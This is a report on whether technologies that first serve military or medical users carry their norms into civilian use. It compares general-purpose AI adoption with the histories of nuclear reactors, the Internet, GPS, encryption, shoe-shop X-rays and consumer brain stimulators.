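### The order in which AI reached its users

Whether AI had a military or medical beachhead depends on the kind of AI. Narrow systems, each built for a single task, partly fit the pattern. In 1991 US military planners used a program called DART to schedule the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War. Project Maven, a military programme that uses computer vision to analyse images, began in 2017 (Steckler, 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to make a diagnostic decision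 without a specialist checking it. It examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, and any primary care clinic can use it.

Even among narrow systems, though, military and medical users often adopted the technology after consumers did. Google Photos was sorting family pictures by face and object in 2015, two years before Maven began. IDx-DR was first in its field, but it remains a tool for clinics and has not led to an equivalent that people use at home.

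General-purpose AI reversed the order completely.

| Date | What arrived | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | The general public |
| April 2023 | GPT-4 inside Epic's patient-record software, to draft replies to patients' messages | A few US hospital systems |
| June 2024 | NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot | US Air Force |
| July 2025 | Contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic | Department of Defense |
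| December 2025 | GenAI.mil, a website offering commercial chatbots, beginning with Google's Gemini | Department of Defense staff |
| January 2026 | ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a person's medical records | The general public |

Civilian products also have far more users. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, two months before the Department of Defense opened GenAI.mil to about 3 million people. More than a million people had used GenAI.mil by February 2026. That is very fast for a military system, but it is a small fraction of the number of people who were already using the same companies' products.

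Patients had been consulting general-purpose chatbots for about three years before the makers offered them a product for that purpose. They did so directly, whereas patients had obtained glucose monitors through clinics. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, it said that over 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI limited its product's intended use by stating that it was not for diagnosis or treatment. Anthropic and Amazon released health features for consumers in the same month.

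### Do safety-critical fields adopt late?

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted this order. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of a method from the development of useful products, and both from diffusion, the slow process in which people and organisations change how they work. Even after a new model is released, a hospital has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that diffusion is slowest where errors are most dangerous, and that many predictive tools in such fields still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

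One example is a tool from Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Part of the problem was that the model used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, so it was partly predicting sepsis from the fact that a doctor had already begun treating it. Such mistakes are harder to catch in models that use more information, and a hospital that has experienced one has good reason to adopt the next tool slowly.

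Counts of users can overstate how much people use AI. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but the time they spent on it made up between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The figure of a million users for GenAI.mil likewise includes anyone who tried it once.

Adoption figures seem to contradict the argument that the medical profession is holding back from AI. A federal analysis of survey data from the American Hospital Association found that 71 per cent of US hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024, up from 66 per cent the year before. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors using AI of some kind rose from 38 per cent in 2023 to 66 per cent in 2024.

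The figures look different when broken down by task. Among hospitals, billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses. Among doctors, paperwork such as visit notes was the most common use, and only about 12 per cent used AI to help with a diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds up fairly well for dangerous tasks but fails for whole professions, because much of the work in a hospital is low-stakes office work. This matters for the beachhead idea too, because a hospital's rules for its billing software have not been tested in high-stakes use and should get no extra credit for coming from a hospital.

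Military use is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI spreads slowly where errors are dangerous. Maven relied mainly on computer vision for years and only recently added large language models. Steckler cites an official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets processed from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. General-purpose AI went from a consumer product to helping select targets for air strikes in under four years, although errors are more dangerous in few tasks, if any.

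Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for military AI, so Maven does not refute their argument. But the exception means their argument covers only medicine, one of the two high-stakes settings in this report. The figures also show only how many targets people processed, without showing how many were wrong.

### What slows the armed forces

The American military has adopted AI much more slowly outside targeting and intelligence. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, identifies eight kinds of barrier to adoption and considers which would remain in a total war with a country such as China. He used autonomous drones as his main case and interviewed officials, engineers and Ukrainian soldiers.

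| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples | Would a total war remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on a small device perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions. | In part |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with an unsuitable drone until 2025. | Yes, after some early resistance |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds. | Mostly |
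| Political obstacles | Thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, and the company let its contract lapse. | Mostly |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. | Only in part |
| Testing requirements | The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew about a year after its 2012 contract but gained clearance for operations only in 2019. | In part, since commanders would still want a minimum of safety |
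| Integration | In 2024 a warship's captain put off an AI software update during fighting with the Houthis because of doubts about using it in combat. | Mostly not |
| Human oversight | Commanders have to approve the use of lethal force. | Mostly not |

Of these obstacles, only testing, human oversight and some of the technical problems have much to do with preventing harm. The others would slow down almost anything. Steckler points out that the Army took twelve years to replace its physical fitness test. When a hospital delays a tool to get evidence that it works, later users can draw on what it learns, but a delay caused by two offices sharing responsibility for one drone produces no such knowledge. Late military adoption is therefore poor evidence that the armed forces are working out careful standards in the meantime.

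The two barriers most likely to leave something useful for civilians are also under pressure. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. Steckler thinks this is a mistake and that the department should modernise testing and oversight while it removes most of the other barriers. He argues that soldiers will not use equipment they distrust, and that poorly tested equipment has killed them before. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War and lost more of them to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

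Ukraine has gone furthest in speeding up approval. Testing and approving an unmanned system there used to take one to two years and now sometimes takes two weeks. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This is a sensible way to learn about cheap drones when the alternative is losing the war. It would be a poor model for a civilian regulator because it relies on the user to notice a failure and stop using the product, which a bystander injured by a faulty delivery drone can't do.

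### What a reversed order leaves of the claim

Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots before most hospitals or military units had an approved version, so soldiers and doctors did not set the first norms for them. The simplest version of the beachhead claim is therefore wrong for chatbots. In Arthur's model, a lead this large favours the product that consumers chose, and this is roughly what happened when GenAI.mil opened with a version of Gemini, which the public already had.

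Rules for civilian AI can still come from a hospital or a defence ministry after the public has started using the technology, because a general-purpose model keeps entering new uses, each with its own starting date. Suppose a hospital in 2026 requires its chatbot to record every suggestion it makes about a patient's medicine, and a chain of care homes copies the requirement when it buys its first chatbot in 2028. The care homes' rule will have come from the hospital, even though the public will have had chatbots for six years by then. For AI, the useful comparison is between the date of a high-stakes rule and the date of the particular use it might have influenced.

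A late high-stakes use should therefore have the most effect on institutions that adopt AI after it, such as government offices, insurers and schools, and the least on individuals who were already using AI. The care homes have a purchasing department, which needs a contract and may copy one from a more demanding buyer. A person who downloads an app accepts the maker's terms and has formed habits without any hospital's influence.

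Some kinds of AI are also hardly used yet. Steckler found that almost all drones in Ukraine still need a human pilot, although startups there sell $300 guidance modules that can keep a drone on its target after it loses contact. If fully autonomous small aircraft become common in war before they are common in cities, they would be a classic military beachhead. With driverless cars, civilian use is ahead. Waymo's taxis already carry the public, and its latest dataset contains over 500,000 hours of driving, far more than any armed force has for the places where it expects to fight.

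## Histories of technologies that began in defence

Tracing a rule from military to civilian use means following one technology at a time. The light-water reactor, the Internet, GPS and encryption are documented well enough to try this. The US armed forces, or people they funded, made choices about the first three that civilians later had to accept. An intelligence agency also tried to set the terms for civilian use of encryption, but failed.

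### The light-water reactor

The US Navy wanted a submarine that could stay under water for weeks, so it needed an engine that used no air and fitted inside a hull. Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, was a stack of more than 430 tons of graphite, uranium and uranium oxide, and it could not turn its heat into power. According to CSBA, a defence research institute in Washington, the submarine project began without a formal requirement or a budget. Hyman Rickover, who later ran the Navy's reactor programme, drafted a letter calling for a nuclear submarine by the mid-1950s, and Admiral Chester Nimitz signed it on 5 December 1947.

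Rickover's engineers settled on ordinary water, which nuclear engineers call "light" water because heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen. The water carries heat away from the fuel and slows down neutrons so that they split more uranium. It slows them in a much smaller space than graphite does, which is a great advantage in a submarine. But it also absorbs some neutrons, so the fuel has to contain a higher proportion of the easily split kind of uranium than natural uranium does. The United States could supply such fuel because it already had enrichment plants for its bombs. The Navy also tried liquid sodium, in the submarine *Seawolf*, but later replaced that reactor with a water-cooled one. *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, went to sea powered by a water-cooled reactor in January 1955.

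Civilian nuclear power inherited this design almost directly. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the country's nuclear programmes, put Rickover in charge of its first full-scale civilian power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. Westinghouse, which had built the reactor for *Nautilus*, adapted a design meant for an aircraft carrier. The station began producing electricity in December 1957. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, compared reactor programmes and described the American commercial light-water reactor as having grown largely out of the submarine programme.

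*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) uses the history of light water reactors to illustrate Arthur's theory of increasing returns. Cowan argues that light water dominated the market despite its reputation as an inferior technology, largely because the Navy had adopted it early and developed it heavily. By the time rival designs were ready for civilian use, light water had a long lead in experience. Yet in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors had seemed the likely winners, according to an article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

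Shippingport produced about 60 megawatts, but by the mid-1970s American companies were running nuclear plants of more than 1,000. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, so a plant seventeen times as large has roughly seventeen times as much heat to remove if its cooling fails. Naval experience with small reactors was of limited use for this problem, and in the 1970s civilian regulators wrote their own detailed rules for emergency cooling.

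US regulators wrote their civilian safety rules for light-water reactors because companies were building that type. Developers of other designs then had to work through requirements that did not fit their reactors, and in 2019 Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write rules that did not assume one technology. The Navy's choice of light-water reactors therefore shaped civilian safety standards indirectly, by determining which hazards they had to cover.

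The evidence that the Navy gave light water its lead is much stronger than the evidence that the world ended up with a worse reactor. France built its own gas-cooled reactors but gave them up for the American type in 1969, largely because of cost. A critic of Cowan can argue that an informed buyer chose the better product, while a defender can reply that light water was cheaper by then because Americans had already built so many. Nobody can observe what gas-cooled reactors would have cost after the same investment. Britain stayed with gas cooling for longer, and its advanced gas-cooled reactors were finished years late and far over budget, which makes it harder to believe that a superior technology lost.

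The Navy also played a smaller part than the simple story suggests. The boiling-water reactor, the other main light-water type, grew out of experiments at Argonne National Laboratory and commercial work by General Electric. The Atomic Energy Commission supported five types of reactor in the mid-1950s. When electricity companies hesitated to buy in the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. These companies already had the lead, whereas Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a better technology to sell at a loss to break a lock-in.

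The timing and the overlap in personnel make a strong case that naval reactors influenced civilian ones. The submarine *Nautilus* sailed nearly three years before the Shippingport power station opened, and the same officer and company worked on both. The best comparison for judging what might have happened without the naval programme is with countries whose governments wanted something else from a reactor. Britain wanted plutonium for bombs, which gas-cooled graphite reactors produce well, and its first civilian power stations were of that type. Canada built neither bombs nor nuclear submarines, and it developed a heavy-water reactor that it still uses, although that work also began in the wartime atomic project. These different starting points led to different civilian reactors, at least for the first decade or two.

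A technology's military ties may also outlast its original transfer to civilian use. Cox et al. (2016) argue that Britain's continued commitment to civilian nuclear power is hard to explain unless it also aims to keep the ability to build nuclear submarines. They note that this motive is not documented anywhere in the literature on British energy policy, so their case is circumstantial.

### The Internet protocols

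The Department of Defense's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), wanted people on a radio network to be able to use the large research computers linked by its ARPANET network. Its engineers needed common rules, or protocols, for passing data between networks that worked quite differently. They also had to assume that parts of the system might be lost in a war. The Internet still uses the protocols they wrote, TCP and IP.

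David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the designers, later explained their priorities. Below the overall aim of connecting existing networks, Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, listed seven goals in order of importance:

1. Communication continues when networks, or the gateways between them, fail.
2. The system supports several types of service.
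3. It works with many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Connecting a new computer takes little effort.
7. Someone can account for the resources that people use.

Accountability here means keeping track of who used how much of the network. An army at war cares more about getting its messages through than about billing for them. Clark thought that a network designed mainly for commercial use would have ranked accountability near the top and survivability near the bottom, the reverse of the military's ranking.

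The top goal led to a principle that Clark called "fate-sharing". In some older networks, the switches in the middle kept track of each conversation, so losing a switch could end the conversation. In the Internet, only the two computers at the ends keep that record. If a gateway fails, the data takes another route and the conversation resumes. The record is lost only if one of the two computers is lost, which would end the conversation anyway.

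Survivability still came second to connecting existing networks. In *Survivability* (2003), an exchange on an engineers' mailing list, one participant asked why a military project had sacrificed some robustness to include those networks. The reply was that a perfectly robust network is little use if it connects to nothing, and that the ability to communicate across networks "makes the whole military survivable".

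Civilians inherited a system that relies on the computers attached to it to behave correctly. Commenting on his paper in 2013, Clark wrote that the design had no way to deal with machines that misbehave. He also found it odd that the word "security" did not appear in the paper. Even the passage about surviving failures did not suggest that someone might cause them deliberately, which is surprising for a network with military goals.

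Vint Cerf, who designed the protocols with Robert Kahn, has given two explanations for the missing security: secrecy and haste. Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start* quotes him describing work at Stanford in the mid-1970s on a secure, classified version of the Internet for the US National Security Agency (NSA). He had access to advanced encryption there but "couldn't share that with my friends". In The Herald's *Internet born with two big flaws, says founding “father” Cerf*, he recalls that after spending five years on the network, he wanted to get it built and see whether it worked.

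Both may be true, but secrecy explains less from 1977, when Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a practical method of encryption that anyone could study. The ARPANET did not switch to TCP/IP until 1983. By then the designers could have used public methods, although encryption was slow on the computers of the time.

Civilian engineers later added much of the missing security at the ends of the network. Since the 1990s, web browsers and websites have been able to encrypt the data they exchange without changes to the gateways in between. The military design made this easy because the end computers could run any software. The core has been much harder to change. In the 1970s the designers considered variable-length addresses but rejected them because they would have been hard for the routers of the day to read quickly. They chose a fixed length that allows about 4.3 billion addresses.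 Engineers published a replacement with far more addresses in the 1990s, but large parts of the Internet still depend on the old one.

Control of the internet also passed to civilians. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the US government paid for the early research, became an important early customer and then deliberately withdrew. The National Science Foundation's main network passed into private hands in 1995. The government later asked the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's protocols, to change them so that officials could lawfully intercept communications. The engineers refused, partly because they thought the change would harm security.

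The Internet's path from military to civilian use is easy to trace, because home computers run later versions of the protocols that ARPA paid for. It is less clear whether the Internet had a beachhead in a high-stakes setting. Vermeer classes it as a technology developed mainly for nonmilitary uses, while Clark says that its designers had a military context in mind. They are describing different aspects of the project, whose goals were military but whose early users included many researchers who could wait if a file arrived late. The design therefore reached civilians with less testing under attack than its origins suggest.

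A network with a commercial origin would very probably have kept better records of use. France's Minitel, an online service run by the national telephone authority, charged users by the minute from the 1980s. Whether a commercial network would have been more secure is much less certain. American telephone companies also trusted the signals on their lines, and hobbyists made free long-distance calls by playing the tones that controlled the switches.

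### GPS

The armed forces wanted aircraft, ships and soldiers to be able to find their position anywhere, in any weather, without revealing it. GPS, which the Department of Defense began in 1973, uses satellites that broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver calculates its position by comparing signals from at least four satellites. It transmits nothing, so an enemy cannot detect it by its signals.

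This choice affected civilians in ways that had little to do with war. The satellites cannot detect who receives their signal, which protects users' privacy. Extra users add nothing to the cost of the signal and are hard to charge, and the US government has kept the service free.

The department degraded the civilian signal by making the satellites' clocks wander slightly and altering the orbital data the satellites broadcast. A radio signal travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a clock error of 100 billionths of a second puts the measured distance out by 30 metres. Military receivers could remove the errors because they had the necessary codes.

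Civilian use nevertheless grew quickly. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course in 1983, President Reagan promised civilian aircraft access to GPS. By 2000 there were more than 4 million users, according to the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), which predicted that the market would grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion within three years.

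Civilians found a way round the degradation of the GPS signal well before the government ended it. In differential GPS, an operator places a receiver at a known position, measures the error in the satellite signals and broadcasts a correction to nearby users. The US Coast Guard offered such a service in the 1990s, correcting errors that the Defense Department had introduced. The degradation also became a problem for the armed forces during the Gulf War, when a shortage of military receivers led troops to use civilian ones. The department switched it off for the duration of the war.

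When the US government stopped degrading civilian GPS signals in May 2000, the receivers people already owned became more accurate overnight, as Jackson (2000) reported in *President orders elimination of 'fudge factor' in satellite positioning system*. The government still controlled the satellites, and the White House explained that the military had developed ways to degrade the signal in one region without affecting users elsewhere. That made the old policy much less valuable to the armed forces, which is probably why they could accept its end.

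Civilian GPS users still depend on a military operator, even though the military no longer degrades their signal. The US Space Force runs the satellites, and telephone networks and banks rely on them for precise time as well as position. Civilians have gained some say, because since 2004 the Departments of Defense and Transportation have jointly chaired the committee that oversees the system. But the basic civilian signal is weak and has no built-in proof of its origin, so others can jam or imitate it. Airliners near war zones now regularly lose their position or receive a false one.

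Other governments reduced their dependence on GPS by building their own satellite navigation systems. The European Union's Galileo is under civilian control, and Russia and China also have systems. A modern phone typically uses several of these at once, so a US decision about GPS affects its owner less than it would have in 2000.

GPS easily passes the tests of order and channel. Galileo offers a partial check on the counterfactual. Its operators have never deliberately degraded its open signal, which suggests that the degradation of the GPS signal did come from military ownership. However, Galileo also reserves an encrypted service for governments. States may therefore want to separate official from ordinary users whoever runs the satellites, although the Europeans already knew the American example when they planned Galileo.

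### Encryption

The NSA had to protect American messages and read foreign ones, so other people's use of good encryption both helped and threatened its work. This conflict mattered little for a long time. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes a small commercial market for encryption before the 1970s, when the most advanced methods were classified and largely confined to military, diplomatic and intelligence use. Then computers began to hold bank records and personal files, and civilians needed encryption too.

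In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, asked for a method to protect the government's unclassified data. It got few responses and asked again in 1974. IBM submitted the design that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and the bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate it. Critics soon accused the NSA of weakening the design so that it could read other people's messages.

The main dispute was about the length of the key, the secret string of ones and zeros that locks and unlocks a message. An attacker with no better method must try every possible key, and each extra digit doubles the work. The finished standard used 56 digits. *Data encryption standard*, an unsigned reference article, describes this as a compromise between the 64 IBM had planned and the 48 the NSA wanted. If a machine could test every 56-digit key in one day, it would need 256 days for 64 digits and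 less than six minutes for 48.

*Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), by the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, largely cleared the NSA. It concluded that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had indirectly helped with the "S-boxes", the tables that scramble the data, but had not tampered with the design. Later evidence supports the finding on the S-boxes. Around 1990, academic researchers published a powerful new attack and found that the S-boxes resisted it unusually well. IBM then confirmed that its designers had known of the attack in the 1970s and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. The NSA had therefore helped to make the standard more resistant to this attack, but had also weakened it by encouraging a shorter key.

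The shorter key became a problem as computers improved. At a workshop in 1976, most participants thought that a machine to search all the keys would cost $10 million to $12 million, take 2 to 10 years to build and then need 6 months to 10 years to run. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman were more pessimistic and estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could search them all in about a day, according to O'Reilly's *Breaking DES*. Most of the scientists whom the Senate committee consulted thought DES would be adequate for at least 5 to 10 years, and it remained the standard for more than 20. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 and broke a DES message in 56 hours.

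Meanwhile the NSA tried to limit what other encryption civilians could have. Accounts of its early conduct differ. Vermeer, drawing on a later history of American cryptology, writes that the agency tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding encryption research and warned an engineers' society that a symposium would break arms export rules. The Senate committee had found no improper pressure on the foundation and had concluded that the NSA employee who wrote to the society acted on his own initiative. In both accounts, NSA officials raised concerns about research grants, and the committee also thought that vague rules were discouraging research.

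In 1979 the NSA began open talks with universities, which Vermeer credits with a period of real agreement about when the government could review research. The agreement did not last, and for the next two decades the government classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could sell it abroad only if they weakened it or made a spare key available to the authorities. By the 1990s banks, hospitals and online shops needed the same strong encryption that the rules restricted, and American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors.

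Opponents also showed that the controls were hard to enforce. The export rules covered PGP, the programmer Philip Zimmermann's encryption software, so supporters printed its source code as a book, which they could legally send abroad, and volunteers scanned it back into a computer. Software companies lobbied Congress, and critics argued in court that the Constitution protected source code as speech. The National Academies concluded in 1996 that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the drawbacks. Within a few years, the government removed most of the restrictions.

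Finnemore and Sikkink's account of norms helps to explain the NSA's defeat. The agency wanted a shared expectation that strong encryption belonged to governments. Once it stopped persuading companies and researchers and relied on the export rules, they had to follow the norm but had little reason to believe in it.

But the rules still affected civilian technology after the norm had failed. Some standards kept an option for weak "export-grade" encryption, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites use it. Vermeer also links export-grade encryption to weaknesses revealed in 2023 in a radio standard used by emergency services. After a law is repealed, engineers may take decades to find every product built to comply with it.

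The bureau's civilian successor then held an open international competition to replace DES. The winner, designed by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. Two years later the US government approved it for classified information, a clear case of spin-on. The NSA's role also changed. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (Landau, 2014) describes how the agency's defensive branch quietly worked to improve the security of civilian communications after the export rules changed, while public attention was on its surveillance.

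Governments used advanced encryption long before most companies did, so it meets the test of order. Government influence reached civilian encryption through a published standard and an export regulator. The export-grade options are the strongest evidence that civilian products would have been different without that influence, because no civilian designer would have offered customers a deliberately weak version without the law. The NSA's effect on DES is harder to judge. Without its advice, the key would probably have been longer, but the S-boxes might have been worse.

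### RAND's comparison with AI

Vermeer compares AI with three technologies that began in defence (nuclear technology, the Internet and encryption) and with genetic engineering, which did not. He asks a few simple questions about each. The table gives his answers for the three defence technologies, and its last column applies the same questions to general-purpose AI.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | General-purpose AI |
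|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it pose serious security or safety risks? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, though people disagree about how large they are |
| Does it have military and civilian uses? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it hard to enter the field? | Yes | Less so over time | No | Hard for those training a leading model, easy for those copying a released one |
| Are there physical parts that a government can control? | Yes | Yes | No | Chips and data centres, but not the finished model |

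None of the three matches AI on every row, so Vermeer's advice is conditional. If AI turns out to be very dangerous and to need scarce equipment, he thinks something like the international control of nuclear materials might work. If it poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the Internet. If it is dangerous and easy to build, he warns against repeating the encryption policy, which set national security against the economy and served neither well.

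The nuclear comparison is weakest on copying. A country that wants a reactor needs fuel and a plant, and inspectors can look for both. A trained AI model is a set of files. Once a company publishes them, anyone with enough storage can copy them, and a government that wanted to withdraw the model would have the same difficulty as the officials who tried to stop the spread of the encryption program PGP. Training a new leading model still takes a large number of specialised chips, so governments have more control over who can build one than over who can use a copy.

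Many of the most capable models, however, are not available to copy. Their makers run them on their own computers and sell access. This makes the models more like GPS, because the operator can give some users a better service than others or change the service for everyone overnight. An armed force operated GPS, but companies operate these models, so a defence ministry that wants civilians to have a weaker version has to persuade the company or get a law passed.

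Private leadership also denies defence ministries the chance to make basic design choices before a civilian market exists. The Navy had that chance with reactors, when Rickover's team chose ordinary water, and ARPA's engineers had it when they ranked their goals before companies sold Internet access. No ministry made comparable choices about chatbots, which reached the public first. A defence ministry can still influence AI through what it buys, but the product's main features already suit other customers. Of the four histories, the last years of encryption policy are probably the closest parallel, because by then the NSA was also trying to influence an industry that had other customers.

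### What four chosen cases can show

Four cases are enough to refute sweeping claims. GPS is a counterexample to the claim that military rules never reach civilians, and encryption to the claim that defence always gets its way. The cases also show that different parts of a technology can have different outcomes. The NSA lost the argument over who could use strong encryption, but weak encryption stayed in products for years.

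In these four cases, civilians tended to change whatever they could without anyone else's cooperation, such as the Internet software on their own computers, and to keep what they could not replace alone, including the satellites, the Internet's addressing system and the reactors that a whole industry knew how to build. If this holds for AI, civilians should be able to drop a military condition easily when it exists only in one customer's contract, while one that affects a model everybody shares should last longer. But this pattern comes from the same four cases it explains, so testing it would require others.

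All four cases are famous, American and from the Cold War, so they cannot show how often military origins matter. Vermeer's selection is limited in a similar way, because he picked technologies that influential people were already proposing as models for AI. A fairer list would include the *Savannah*, a merchant ship powered by a light-water reactor, which entered service in 1962. This was much closer to the Navy's use of reactors than a power station was, and the ship could draw on the same naval experience. But it cost too much to run, the US government laid it up about ten years later, and only a handful of nuclear cargo ships followed.

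## Histories of technologies that began in medicine

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that professional training spreads norms. If so, medicine should be an easier case for the beachhead claim than defence, and medical caution should persist when a technology spreads beyond the clinic. X-rays, electrical brain stimulation and the electrocardiogram all spread this way, with very different results.

### X-rays in the shoe shop

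From the 1920s to the 1950s, many shoe shops owned an X-ray machine called a shoe-fitting fluoroscope. Customers put their feet into an opening near the bottom of a wooden cabinet, almost directly on top of the X-ray tube, and looked through a viewing port at a moving image of their foot bones inside the outline of the shoe. Two more ports let a parent and the salesperson look at the same time.

The shoe-fitting fluoroscope had both military and medical origins. ORAU's *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*, from an American museum of radiation instruments, says Jacob Lowe, a Boston physician, has the strongest claim to inventing it. During the First World War, Lowe built a device for examining injured servicemen's feet without removing their boots. He showed a version for shops at a shoe retailers' convention in 1920.

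Scientists already knew that X-rays were dangerous. According to Wisconsin 101's *the rise and fall of shoe fitting fluroscopes*, many X-ray pioneers had died painful and well-publicised deaths by the 1920s. But nobody published measurements of the radiation from the shoe-shop machines until the late 1940s. These showed that a typical 20-second viewing exposed the feet to 7 to 14 roentgens, an old unit of X-ray exposure. In 1946 the American Standards Association had set a limit of 2 roentgens per five seconds, or 8 in 20 seconds. More than 60 per cent of the machines inspectors checked exceeded it. The highest rate in one 1949 set of measurements would have delivered 116 roentgens in 20 seconds.

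The rest of the body received less radiation. A 20-second look gave the pelvis between 30 and 170 millirem. Radiation experts now recommend that members of the public receive no more than 100 millirem a year over the whole body. Radiation also leaked into the shop, where the staff spent all day.

ORAU knows of no reported injuries to customers, but a saleswoman who had used a machine 10 to 20 times a day for ten years developed dermatitis of the hands, and a shoe model suffered such a severe burn that surgeons had to amputate her leg. The lack of customer reports is weak evidence of safety, because radiation can cause cancer decades later and nobody has the records needed to follow up with customers.

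By the early 1950s there were about 10,000 shoe-fitting fluoroscopes in the United States, 3,000 in Britain and 1,000 in Canada. In 1957 Pennsylvania became the first state to ban them, 37 years after Lowe's demonstration and about nine years after warnings began to appear in American journals. Most other states followed, although the dates are uncertain. Wisconsin 101 counts 34 bans by 1960, while AuntMinnie's *FDA reviews history of 'shoe-fitting fluoroscope'* (2017), which reports an FDA historian's work, counts 33 by 1970. Historians have found no British or Canadian law against the machines, and some shops in both countries used them until at least 1970.

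Shoe shops that X-rayed customers' feet used medicine's prestige long before they adopted its caution. Advertisements told parents to guard their children's "foot health". The Henry Ford museum's *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope* (2025) describes salespeople recommending yearly or even quarterly X-rays for children, much as a doctor might recommend check-ups. Even the safety limits helped sales. Manufacturers worried about different rules in every state, so they asked a professional body for a uniform standard and then advertised that they met it.

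The makers also distinguished fitting shoes from practising medicine. One company's installation instructions told shops to send anyone who wanted a bone condition diagnosed to a doctor or an X-ray laboratory. But the distinction had little legal significance at the time, because the United States did not require medical devices to be approved before sale until 1976. The FDA never acted against the shoe machines because it had no authority over products that emit radiation until about 1971. Some local regulators put the machine back under medical control. The District of Columbia allowed only licensed physiotherapists to operate it, and Massachusetts allowed only licensed physicians.

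Part of the problem was that medical users of X-rays were not consistently cautious, so shoe shops were unlikely to inherit careful habits from them. Between 1941 and 1943, for example, a first-aid fluoroscope at a California shipyard injured 57 workers.

### Brain stimulation for patients and for gamers

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) sends a weak current, usually no more than 2 milliamps, between electrodes on the scalp. Researchers have tested it on depression and many other conditions since the early 2000s, usually with trained staff who screen the participants. The equipment is little more than a battery, wires and electrodes, and by 2011 hobbyists were building their own. In 2013 a company began selling a headset called foc.us to video gamers. By 2015 stimulators were being marketed to the public with slogans such as "Charge your mind", and at least nine companies were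 selling them.

A headset for gamers can be nearly identical to one for patients and still escape medical device law in the United States. This is how a change in the maker's claims can have that effect:

1. The law defines a medical device by its intended use. A product counts if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. The way it works does not decide the matter.
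2. The FDA works out the intended use mainly from what the maker writes on labels and in advertisements.
3. Suppose a company writes that its headset treats depression. The headset is then a medical device, and the FDA puts it in Class III, the highest of three risk classes. The company has to show that it is safe and effective before selling it.
4. The company now deletes "treats depression" and writes "sharpens your focus". It no longer claims to treat a disease, so the first part of the definition does not apply.
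5. The part about bodily functions could still apply, but read literally it would also cover treadmills and high-heeled shoes. In a series of cases about wrinkle creams, federal courts asked whether the maker's claim sounded medical or drug-like. The FDA's chief lawyer took a similar position in 2002. On this reading, a headset for focus is outside the law.
6. The company still has to follow general rules on product safety and honest advertising, but it does not need to run a clinical trial first.

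Lawyers disagree about the fifth step, since a claim such as "make your synapses fire faster" is hard to read as anything but a claim about a bodily function. *Limited output transcranial electrical stimulation 2023 (LOTES-2023)*, an industry standard for these products (Bikson, Ganho-Ávila and colleagues, 2023), takes the cautious view that the FDA may class any of them as a medical device, whatever the stated purpose. It also notes that an agency can have authority over a product and choose not to use it. In 2015 the company Thync said that the FDA had exempted its mood-altering headset because it was for recreation, but the FDA's letter is not public.

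Makers clearly understood that their wording mattered, as seven of the nine companies selling stimulators in 2015 had a health or medical disclaimer on their websites. In the only known enforcement case up to then, an FDA engineer concluded that a small Californian firm's kit was a medical device and alerted the state's health department, which forced a recall of several hundred kits.

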